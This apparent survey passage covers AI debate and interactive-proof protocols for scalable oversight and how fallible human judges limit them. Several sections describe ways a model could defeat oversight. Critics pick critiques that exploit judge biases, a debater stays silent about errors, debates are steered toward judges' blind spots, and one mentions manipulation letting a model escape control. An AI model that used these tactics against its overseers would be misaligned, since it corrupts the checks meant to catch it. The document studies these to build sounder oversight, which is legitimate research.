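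The proof also shows that a Bob of limited size exists without providing a practical way to build him. It starts with uniform estimates and repeatedly corrects them against the true answers, which nobody can feasibly compute for hard questions. Developers would have to hope that training finds such a Bob. His strategy depends on Alice's, and he wins on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some.

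An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, and this definition caused a mistake in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and repaired it. The July 2026 version instead limits the error in the overall probability of each smaller claim.

### Third reply: pick claims by how much depends on them

Li and colleagues cover the same class of problems with a simpler rule. They take Bob's random check of the papers Alice has marked and extend it to other kinds of argument, using a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. They show that this quantity is equivalent to the stability parameter ρ.

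Each of Alice's answers gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the answers under this condition. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 marks gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

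Bob picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate then continues with that answer, and after d levels a person judges the last claim. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.

| Alice's argument | Errors that would overturn it | ρ | Chance of picking an error, at least | Chance of catching her after five levels, at least |
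|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 882 |
| All ten blocks are free of divisors | 1 of the 10 | 10 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 312.5 million |

The last column assumes that every level uses the same kind of argument. These chances are small, but an honest Alice who makes no mistakes never loses, so a single loss proves that she said something false. With the first argument in the table, catching a false claim with 99% probability takes about 4,060 debates, each ending with one human judgement. Checking everything at five levels of 99 papers would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

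Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers. He doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, so she can't defeat him by hiding an error where he won't recognise it. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, and neither debater needs to know the other's strategy. Both properties are improvements on prover-estimator debate.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. Their proof lets Bob and the judge work together, see Alice's whole tree of claims and choose their questions as they go. To be right 99% of the time about the first argument in the table, Bob and the judge still need at least about 860 questions between them, provided that the lowest-level claims are all different. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the number of questions it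 uses is within a modest factor of this bound for each individual argument.

The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the same tree with a single human judgement, but only because Bob works through all 9.5 billion claims himself. Li and colleagues call this infeasible in most cases. But a trained critic may not be as ignorant as the bound assumes. If it has learned what makes people distrust a paper, it can start with the most doubtful paper and may find the flaw much sooner. Li and colleagues think future protocols will have to drop the assumption that human judgement is a complete black box, though they consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a piece of code.

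Neither of the last two protocols suits arguments in which every step must be right. In a proof with 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, and the claim that a program sorts every list is likewise false if the program fails on a single list. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that the debaters give a computer formal proofs of the mathematical claims to check, and use debate for claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. The sorting program with the hidden trigger would then fail the computer's check, because no valid formal proof of its correctness exists.

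### Do the critic and the answerer have to be equally strong?

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Developers can approximate equal ability by having one model play both parts. In 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, stronger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but they were also better at criticising their own summaries. The critic therefore kept up with the answerer on summarisation, though less consistently on the artificial tasks.

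Two copies of a model can have different information. The copy that wrote the sorting program chose the two primes, while the copy that reviews it has only their product. Making both copies more capable doesn't help until they can factor 600-digit numbers. Even a critic that is much more capable than the answerer in general could miss this flaw, so equal ability doesn't guarantee that the critic will find it.

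How strong the critic has to be also depends on the protocol. In the debate of Irving and colleagues, Bob must be able to find any error Alice can make. In doubly-efficient debate, he can be far weaker than a dishonest Alice, so the objection about equal abilities doesn't apply, but he will miss errors if he can't carry out the agreed procedure. In prover-estimator debate, he may need considerably more computing power than Alice. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only calculates weights and draws a claim at random, which an ordinary program could do if Alice keeps each step simple enough.

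The second part of the objection, about truthfulness, is harder to answer. A zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to expose Alice during training, but Chen and colleagues note that this makes one debater truthful only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their protocols use a single prover and avoid this assumption.

The question becomes more urgent after training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proposes that the two models then keep debating without human judges, and that users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob has learned to stay silent about certain errors, users will accept them even though he has enough computing power to find them. With the protocol of Li and colleagues, developers could let a simple program they trust make Bob's choices, so they would no longer depend on a second model's honesty. A person would still have to judge the last claim in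 each debate.

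## Is the judge a sound verifier?

Every protocol described so far ends with a person deciding a small question, such as whether one clause is unfair or whether one paper supports a claim. If the person gets it wrong, the guarantee fails. Soundness has to hold for every message a prover could send, including ones that would almost never come up by accident, so a low error rate is not enough.

### Average errors and chosen errors

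Suppose a developer tests a judge on 1,000 false critiques of correct answers, and the judge accepts 50 of them. Its false acceptance rate is 5% for critiques like those in the test. Suppose also that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same critique, and that each new false critique has an independent 5% chance of fooling it. A critic that writes one false critique then has a 5% chance of making the judge reject a correct answer. If the critic writes 20 drafts and can tell which ones will work, its chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 drafts, it is above 99%.

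This calculation depends on why the judge errs. If the 5% comes from lapses of attention that could happen with any critique, all the drafts are equally likely to fool the judge and the critic gains nothing by choosing among them. Choosing helps the critic when the errors depend on the critique, for instance because the judge doesn't know some fact or holds a mistaken belief.

Let p(c) be the probability that the judge accepts critique c of a correct answer. The average error is the mean of p(c) over some collection of critiques, while the soundness error is the largest value of p(c) over all possible critiques. If a single false critique always convinces the judge, the soundness error is 100%, even if a test of a million ordinary critiques would probably not include that critique.

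Training that rewards whatever the judge accepts can lead a critic to such critiques even if it never plans a deception. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that, in research written by AI agents, optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows the same concentration. Their judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With random pixels, its errors were scattered over many digits. When a dishonest debater chose some of the pixels, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 was especially easy. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules caused this. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

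The average error is still the right measure if nothing selects critiques for their effect on the judge, for example when a fixed program lists possible bugs. But a developer who measures a judge's error rate before training a critic against that judge cannot assume the rate will stay the same afterwards.

### Does a human verdict define the truth or report it?

The theorems about debate treat the human as an oracle, whose verdicts are correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead treats the human as the verifier, who can make mistakes when checking.

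Suppose a tired lawyer approves an unfair clause. The clause counts as fair if we treat the lawyer as an oracle, but if we treat the lawyer as a verifier, it is still unfair and the lawyer has made a mistake.

Each role suits different tasks. When a customer chooses between two logos, there may be no fact beyond the customer's preference. But whether two conference sessions overlap depends on the timetable, not the organiser's opinion. Zhang and colleagues limit their theory to statements that are either true or false, so it doesn't cover preferences, creative work or contested judgements.

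Many tasks in AI oversight fall in between. No record settles whether a clause is unfair, but the lawyer's verdict at the end of a long day may differ from the one they would give after a week's study. A developer could define the truth as the considered verdict, but would mostly collect hurried verdicts during training.

Even a small error rate can undo a guarantee that treats the judge's verdicts as correct by definition. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a single loss proves that Alice said something false, and about 4,060 debates were enough to catch a false claim about the 99 papers. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong at random, an honest Alice loses about 41 of the 4,060 debates, and a dishonest one may lose only about 45. Chance typically shifts these numbers by about six, so the developers can no longer tell the two apart by counting losses. They could with many more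 debates, but only if they knew the judge's error rate very precisely.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. It leaves open whether debate can still work if the oracle errs on a limited but arbitrary set of questions, or on a set chosen at random.

### A theorem for judges who make mistakes

In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a model makes a claim, which can be an answer or a critique of an answer. A person then checks details of the claim for a limited number of rounds. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim, even though it may be true.

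Two numbers describe how a check can go wrong in each round:

- The false-pass bound q: if the claim is false and the person does the check correctly, the check still passes with probability at most q.
- The execution bound c: the person does the check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the model has said.

In the worst case, a check that the person does incorrectly always passes. A false claim therefore fails a round with probability at least c(1 − q), and passes it with probability at most

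q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below δ, the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%.

Under the soundness theorem, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions. The evidence for a false claim behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 in a game that is at best fair. It either grows by a factor of 1/q̄, with probability at most q̄, or drops to zero. On average it never grows, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

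Completeness also depends on the model. Let a be the minimum probability that an honest model gives an answer good enough to pass a correct check. If a true claim must pass K checks, and a and c are the same in every round, the person accepts it with probability at least (ac)ᴷ.

Each extra check gives both false and true claims another chance to fail. The table shows this for q = 1/2 and a model that always answers well (a = 1).

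| Passed checks required | False claim accepted at most, c = 0.9 | True claim accepted at least, c = 0.9 | False claim accepted at most, c = 0.99 | True claim accepted at least, c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | 51% | 99% |
| 3 | 17% | 73% | 13% | 97% |
| 5 | 5.03% | 59% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 35% | 0.1% | 90% |

Suppose the developer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With c = 0.99, any number of checks from five to ten meets both targets. With c = 0.9, the bounds don't guarantee both targets, no matter how many checks the developer uses.

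The person needs many more checks if each one covers only a small part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If one requirement fails, checking a random requirement finds the failure only 1% of the time. With c = 0.9, the person needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% threshold. The chance of doing all 332 without a mistake is less than one in a quadrillion.

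A critique that names a conflict needs only one check. If a critic says that Lee's keynote and panel overlap, the judge compares the times of the two events. A judge who does this correctly never accepts a false critique, so q = 0 and q̄ = 1 − c, which is 10% when c = 0.9.

A second look at the same two times would reduce the 10% to 1% only if a person who got it wrong the first time still has a 90% chance of getting it right the second time. Suppose the organiser wrongly believes that back-to-back sessions conflict, and the critic objects that one session ends at 10:30 and the next starts at 10:30. The organiser will accept this false critique however often they check the times, so c is close to zero for such a person and critique.

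### Five small checks or one large one

Zhang and colleagues use matrix multiplication to show how dividing up a review can help. A model claims that a matrix C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 20 rows and 20 columns. The person can multiply A by B and compare the result with C. Alternatively, they can use a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977:

1. Choose a random column t of zeros and ones.
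2. Multiply B by t, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t, and check that the two final columns agree.

This check never rejects a correct product, and it misses an incorrect one at most half the time, so q = 1/2. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the model's answer C has 9 as its last entry instead of 8. The check catches this error whenever the second entry of t is 1, which is true of two of the four possible columns. For t = (0, 1), A(Bt) is (4, 8), while Ct is (4, 9).

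Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one direct multiplication that takes the same total effort. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Review | False claim accepted at most | True claim accepted at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

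With the direct method, a mistake by the person may let a false claim through, although the method would be perfect if the person never made one. With the smaller checks, a false claim has to pass all five to be accepted. Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets, because with four the false acceptance bound is too high, at 6.5%, and with six the bound on true acceptance drops below 90%.

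This result depends on numbers that Zhang and colleagues assumed. They gave the direct multiplication a mental load of 0.20 and each small check a load of at most 0.014, although the five checks together take about three-quarters as many arithmetic operations as the direct method. If the direct method has a load of 0.10 instead, the method meets both targets, and it does almost as well as the five checks on false acceptance and better on true acceptance. The example shows that splitting a review can help, but not how often it does.

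The theorems take q and c as given. For some tasks, q can be derived mathematically, as in Freivalds' check. c is harder to justify because it has to hold after every possible exchange. A model could give accurate details but arrange them so that the person is more likely to misread them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is no evidence for such a bound, and they have not measured c for human reviewers. Their theorem assumes that the judge is reliable enough on each check, but does not show that any judge is.

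### An hour is not polynomial time

A polynomial time bound limits only how fast the work grows with the length of the input, so a check that meets it may still take a person more than an hour.

For a conference with S sessions, Zhang and colleagues' list contains S² requirements, so the time needed to check it grows polynomially, which is modest by the standards of complexity theory. At 20 seconds per requirement, an organiser can check all 100 requirements for ten sessions in about 33 minutes. The same procedure takes more than 55 hours for a hundred sessions, which have 10,000 requirements.

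Polynomial time also stops separating easy problems from hard ones when inputs have a maximum length, as they do for a human judge, who can read only so many pages in an hour. A program could in principle store the answer for every input up to that length in an enormous table and look it up, so every problem would count as easy.

Zhang and colleagues replace the growth rate with a formula for the execution bound:

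c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / r(ξ)).

Here e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the person's expertise, including their tools, and ℓ is the load, or how much they must read and keep in mind. The functions f and r don't decrease as expertise rises, and f doesn't decrease as effort rises. If the person splits a fixed budget among more checks, each gets less effort and becomes less reliable. In one example, reviews of two to four checks meet both error targets with a budget of 20 units, and a budget of 180 units extends that range to two to ten checks. The formula is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data about people.

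The judge's limited memory may be less of an obstacle in theory than it seems. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive ones at a time. Such debates can still settle every question in PSPACE. They add that people with this restriction may be weaker judges or make more errors.

Lack of expertise is harder to work around. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. Suppose both debaters accept that left adjoints are unique, that forgetful functors are unique, and that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. But the judge can't tell whether "unique" means the same thing each time, and must rely on the other debater to object if it doesn't. Irving and colleagues expect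 readers to feel uneasy about this procedure, and ask whether people are good at checking the logic of statements they don't understand.

### Asking several judges

A natural remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the majority verdict. If three judges each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

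The error drops from 20% to 10.4%. With five judges it is 5.8%, and with eleven it is about 1.2%.

The judges may instead share a bias. Suppose one false critique in ten is misleading and each judge accepts it 90% of the time, while each judge accepts the other nine 12% of the time. Each judge still accepts about 20% of false critiques. A majority of three accepts about 13% of them, and a majority of eleven about 10%. Adding more judges can't reduce the error much further, because the majority almost always accepts the misleading critiques.

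Voting makes matters worse when the critic chooses its critiques, because a majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely, including when it is wrong. A misleading critique fools one judge 90% of the time but a majority of three 97% of the time.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't ensure independence either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that shared weights, training data and training methods may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

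Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, a shared tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. For example, the argument "All plant products are healthy; tobacco is a plant product; so tobacco is healthy" is logically valid, although its first premise is false. Someone with belief bias may call the logic faulty because they don't believe the conclusion.

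In a debate, Alice could exploit this bias by opening with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob has only one line of argument, and it may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since Alice doesn't dispute the premise, the debate may never address it, and the judge may dismiss Bob's argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests debate under similar conditions, giving about half of its judges an incorrect belief at the start. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

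Irving and colleagues list several remedies besides voting. Developers could give more weight to better judges. On this point, Irving and colleagues cite Stanovich and West, who partly predicted belief bias from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions or practice might also help. The evidence on working conditions is mixed. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that time pressure affects belief bias, but Evans and colleagues did not in 2009. It may also be enough to know which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those.

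The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks whether developers could improve training by weighting each verdict by the rater's confidence. This should help if raters tend to know when they are guessing. It could make training worse if a bias makes them confident in wrong verdicts, as a familiar false belief often does.

### Errors in unknown places

Some theorists try to design protocols that tolerate a limited number of wrong verdicts. Chen and colleagues study computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They argue that any sensible use of human judgement should have this property, since people make mistakes. Developers could add it by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

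Redundancy works better against scattered errors than against concentrated ones. Suppose a lawyer reviews a contract of 200 clauses and has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each one. The chance of at least one error is about 87%. If five such lawyers vote on each clause, the chance that the majority gets at least one clause wrong is about 0.2%. But if an opponent can choose where the errors occur, a single lawyer needs to make only one wrong verdict out of 200, or 0.5%, to change the result. With five lawyers, three wrong verdicts on the same clause are enough. That is three out of 1,000, or 0.3%, so by this measure the review is slightly less robust with five lawyers than with one.

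*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) addresses concentrated errors. Irving assumes that human verdicts are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In his protocol, one debater, Bob, picks a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever a selected question comes up in the debate, Bob can replace the human verdict with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size.

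Suppose the only questions are whether each of 99 papers supports a claim, and ε is 10%. Bob can change at most nine verdicts. If 66 papers support the claim, at least 57 still do, so Alice keeps her majority. But if Alice argues that all 200 clauses of a contract are fair, and ε is 1%, Bob can win by declaring one fair clause unfair. The protocol's protection against systematic errors therefore means that Alice can't rely on arguments that depend on every verdict.

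Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, which makes it far too large to write down. Irving suggests replacing it with a frozen copy of Bob, named Cliff. Whenever a question for the human comes up, the protocol resets Cliff to the same state and asks him whether to reject the human's verdict. Developers can ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many verdicts. Irving notes that Cliff would need to have thought out a lot in advance, which could be very hard. What the protocol achieves is also less clear if the debaters have limited computing power.

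A deeper problem is how to measure ε. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally see, but debaters who play to win may steer every debate towards questions from that 1%, and then the final verdict could be wrong every time. Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters put to people. They can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly, however strange the questions are.

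Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asks how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Someone replies that larger teams of experts could spend more time on some of the questions. The same person also suggests raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little, but concedes that this option "isn't amazing". The second method finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful. That value may be smaller than the share of questions that people get wrong.

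### How good does the judge have to be?

Irving and colleagues argue that human limits may matter less than all this suggests. In their PSPACE theorem, the judge only has to make a simple check, such as the one primality test at the end of the debate about primes. A brilliant mathematician who judges the circuit debate can settle no more questions than anyone else who understands AND and OR. They conclude that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the models limits debate in practice. If people are above that threshold, debate could let them supervise models far more capable than they are.

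The argument also holds if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. In the circuit debate, the judge gives only one verdict, however large the circuit is. If the judge errs at most 1% of the time on each possible gate, an honest debater who plays perfectly wins at least 99% of the time. Errors don't build up from round to round, as they do in a review that requires passing many checks. But the 1% limit has to hold even for the gate this judge finds hardest, because a dishonest debater can try to steer the debate there.

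A person with a pencil and enough time can probably meet this standard for logic gates. It is much less clear whether anyone can meet it for clauses, research papers or moral questions, which don't break down into gates. Irving and colleagues accept that sophisticated arguments may depend on concepts the judge can't understand and nobody can formalise. They don't say where the threshold lies, and call it an empirical question whether people are above it.

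"AI safety via debate" suggests that a single short sentence is unlikely to manipulate a person into doing something dangerous. If the rules keep statements short, a manipulative debater would need several, and the opponent could expose the attempt between them and win. Developers might also notice early successes, for instance if one model suddenly starts to win whenever it speaks first. That warning would come too late if the first successful manipulation let a dangerous model escape their control.

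This defence requires an opponent who recognises the manipulation and a judge who listens to the warning. A judge who reads a lone critique has no such opponent. Zhang and colleagues instead protect the judge by counting only passed checks as evidence, so a persuasive explanation adds nothing to a claim's score. However, the model's answers can still influence which checks the person chooses and how well they carry them out.

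Having an opponent doesn't guarantee that the judge's biases will shrink either. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to learn how to influence belief bias, which helps the honest side only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. They propose a simple way to test whether a debate is working, which is to ask the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the last statements still swing the judge from one side to the other, the verdict depends on who spoke last.

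## Adding randomness and questions from the judge

In most of the protocols so far, the judge only rules on what the critic or debaters present, but the verifier in an interactive proof can also toss coins and question the prover.

### Random checks and pointed ones

Suppose an answer lists 1,000 references, and the judge can check them one at a time. If 5% are false, a judge who checks 60 at random will find at least one false reference about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.954. If only one is false, the judge will find it in 60 random checks just 6% of the time, and would need 950 checks to reach 95%. If a critic knows which reference is false and names it, the judge needs to check only that one.

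When no errors turn up, random checks give the judge better evidence than a critic does. A critic's silence means little unless the critic is able and willing to report flaws. But if 60 randomly chosen references are all correct, the judge has good evidence that less than 5% of the list is false, without having to trust anyone. A judge can sensibly use random checks to rule out widespread errors and a critic to look for rare ones.

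The judge has to choose the references unpredictably. If the model that wrote the list can predict which 60 the judge will check, it can put the false ones among the others. People are poor at choosing at random, so the judge should use dice or a computer.

For some tasks, the judge can demand evidence in a form that spreads any error throughout it. According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, anyone with a certificate for an NP question can rewrite it in a coded form that a verifier can test by reading only three randomly chosen bits. Each test has a fixed chance of exposing a false claim, however long the certificate is. But the theorem applies only if the check can be written as a program. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the theorem is false once the check includes a black box, such as human judgement.

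### Coins before or after the critique

Two of the simplest proof systems with coins are called MA and AM, after Merlin and Arthur. The letters give the order of play. In MA, the critic writes a critique w of the answer x, and the judge then uses coin tosses to check it. The error limits are

if the critique's claim is true: ∃w Pr[V(x, w) = 1] > 2/3
if the critique's claim is false: ∀w Pr[V(x, w) = 1] < 1/3.

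Without the randomness, this would be the definition of NP. As in other interactive proofs, repeating the protocol can make both error probabilities as small as the judge likes.

Randomness helps with false counts, which are hard to refute with a single example. In an earlier example, the answer was that at least 400 of 1,000 customer comments were complaints, when the true number was 300. To refute this with certainty, a critic had to show the judge 601 comments that weren't complaints. In MA, the critic can list the 700 comments that it says aren't complaints, and the judge checks 20 of them at random. If the answer were right, at least 100 of the 700 would be complaints, and the judge would have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. Without the critic's list, the judge would need a random sample of about 200 comments to tell 30% complaints from 40% this reliably.

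In AM, the judge tosses the coins first and uses the result to choose a question. Suppose a critic claims that at least 80% of the pages in a 1,000-page report contain a serious error, while the answerer says at most 20% do. The judge picks ten pages at random, and the critic has to show a serious error on at least five of them. The critic succeeds at least 99% of the time if it is right, and at most about 3% of the time if the answerer is right. In MA, the critic would have to write down 800 errors before the judge chose any pages.

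Anything provable in MA is also provable in AM. Suppose a critique is 100 bits long, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible critiques. The judge repeats the check until any particular false critique passes with probability at most 2⁻¹¹⁰. The chance that the coin flips let any false critique pass is then at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The judge can therefore announce the coin flips before the critic writes the critique, and there will almost certainly be no false critique that passes.

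### A question only the judge can answer

A judge can confirm some claims that have no known short certificate by asking a question whose answer the prover can't see. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. The renumbering is a certificate that they are isomorphic, but nobody knows how to give a short certificate for every pair that isn't.

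Suppose graph G has six points in a single ring, and graph H has six points in two separate triangles. Both have six lines, and every point lies on two of them. To prove that G and H aren't isomorphic, the prover takes a test:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. The judge renumbers its points at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph the judge chose.

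If the judge chose H, the prover might see the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. These form two triangles, so the prover answers H. A prover with enough computing power always answers correctly if the graphs aren't isomorphic. But if both graphs are rings of six with different numbering, each renumbered ring is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

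With six points the judge can see the triangles, but the test works just as well for graphs too large for the judge to compare, and the judge then learns that the graphs differ without learning how.

A critic could try to show in the same way that it can distinguish two sets of medical images that look alike to the judge, but the result would be harder to interpret. Random renumbering removes every clue except the graph's structure, whereas the critic might tell the images apart by their file format. Even if the critic detects a real difference, it may not be a flaw.

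The coin must stay secret in this test, because a prover who saw it would always answer correctly. Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem implies that there is also a protocol with public coins, which works by counting. If the graphs have n points and no symmetries, each has n! numbered versions. Together they have 2 × n! versions if they aren't isomorphic, but only n! if they are. The judge announces a random condition and asks the prover for a version that meets it. The prover is more likely to find one if the graphs aren't isomorphic, because there are twice as many versions to choose from.

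### What more rounds add

Babai and Moran showed that, with a single prover, adding a fixed number of rounds to AM doesn't expand what it can prove, essentially because the judge can repeat the checks enough times to safely toss all the coins at the start. But in a debate, theorists expect each extra statement to add a level of the polynomial hierarchy. An opponent can search for the one event that defeats a plan, while random coin tosses will probably hit such an event only if there are many of them.

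Adi Shamir proved, however, that one prover can convince a coin-flipping judge of any true claim in PSPACE, just as two debaters can, if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proof".

The main idea is to turn logic into arithmetic. Write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Then "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. For example, the condition "(x or y) and z" becomes

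g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z.

Adding up g over all eight combinations of 0 and 1 gives the number of combinations that meet the condition, which is 3. Suppose the prover claims that it is 4. Both sides do their arithmetic modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The exchange goes like this:

1. The judge asks for the sum as a function of x, with y and z already added up. The true function is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it has to send a false function, such as 2x + 1.
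2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of x. The prover's function gives 15, but the true value is 8, so the prover now has to defend another false number.
3. They do the same for y and then for z. Finally, the judge works out g for the three random numbers and compares the result with the prover's last value.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false function gives the true value for at most one of the 101 numbers. The prover's chance of escaping detection in three rounds is therefore less than 3%. With 100 variables and a larger modulus, the exchange takes 100 rounds, although there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values.

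This method can prove that an answer has no flaws. For the sorting program, the judge can translate "the program fails on this list" into a logical formula, and the prover can show that the number of solutions is zero. However, the prover may need enormous computing power to work out the sums.

Letting the judge toss coins helps much less in a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that if the result can depend on all n input bits, a judge who tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. For a million input bits, this lowers the minimum only from 20 bits to 17.

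The proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and require opposite verdicts. For each pair, it constructs a debate that could have taken place about either input, so the judge has to read the differing bit to tell the inputs apart. A judge who reads too little misses most of these bits and gives the wrong verdict about 44% of the time. The theorem covers only judges who toss coins while reading a finished debate, not judges who ask random questions during it.

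### Why the theorem fails for human judgement

At the end of the counting protocol, the judge has to work out g for numbers such as 7. This is easy when g is a formula. But g might depend on a lawyer's verdict on whether a clause is fair, where x is 1 if the tenant is a company and 0 if the tenant is a person. The lawyer can give a verdict for either kind of tenant, but x = 7 doesn't describe any tenant, so the judge can't do the final check and the protocol fails.

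In a debate, the judge asks the lawyer only about companies and people. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem about debate and PSPACE therefore relativises, while Shamir's theorem does not.

A better protocol can't fix this in general. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles. For almost all oracles, there are also coNP questions that no single prover can settle. Goldreich (2003), in a note of the same title, contrasts this with the proof by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan that IP contains all of coNP when there is no oracle. One prover can therefore establish that a sorting program has no flaws, but no general method lets it do the same for a contract whose clauses only a lawyer can judge.

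| Rounds | One prover, judge with coins | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | AM | One level for each statement |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many, with an oracle | Less than PSPACE for almost all oracles | PSPACE |

This is the main reason for the UK AISI's 2025 rule that a result about interactive proofs must relativise. Guan and colleagues give a different reason, that nobody knows what capabilities future AI will have. The rule is only a rough guide, and stronger methods remain available whenever a computer can do the checking. The oracles in these theorems are also random, so their answers follow no pattern, whereas a lawyer who finds one clause unfair will probably object to similar clauses. A protocol that used such patterns might avoid the impossibility results.

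### One prover and many human judgements

Cryptographers call a proof system an argument if it only has to protect the judge from liars with limited computing power, and they call an argument succinct if checking it takes much less work than the original computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) rules out succinct arguments from a single prover for general computations that consult a random oracle. ("ROM" stands for "random oracle model".) Chen and colleagues explain that some computations depend on all of the oracle's answers, as the approval of the 200-clause contract does, so the judge has to check them all.

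Chen and colleagues therefore turn to robust tasks, which tolerate a small share of wrong answers. For example, if 66 of 99 papers support a research claim, a prover who denies the majority has to misreport at least 17 of them. The protocol has three steps:

1. The prover writes down every question and answer, and sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list later without the judge noticing.
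2. The prover gives a short proof that these answers lead to the claimed result. This step involves no human judgement, so ordinary proof systems work.
3. The judge picks random entries, and the prover reveals them. A person then answers the same questions and compares the answers.

Sixteen of these checks expose the lie about 95% of the time. For 99,000 papers with the same two-thirds support, 17 checks are enough. But a prover who hides one unfair clause among 200 has to misreport only one answer, and the judge would need 190 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Like any random check, the protocol can easily miss rare flaws, so it can't replace a critic who looks for them.

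Robustness is also harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a reviewer might first ask which country's law governs a contract, and then ask about each clause under that law. A wrong answer to the first question can change all the other answers.

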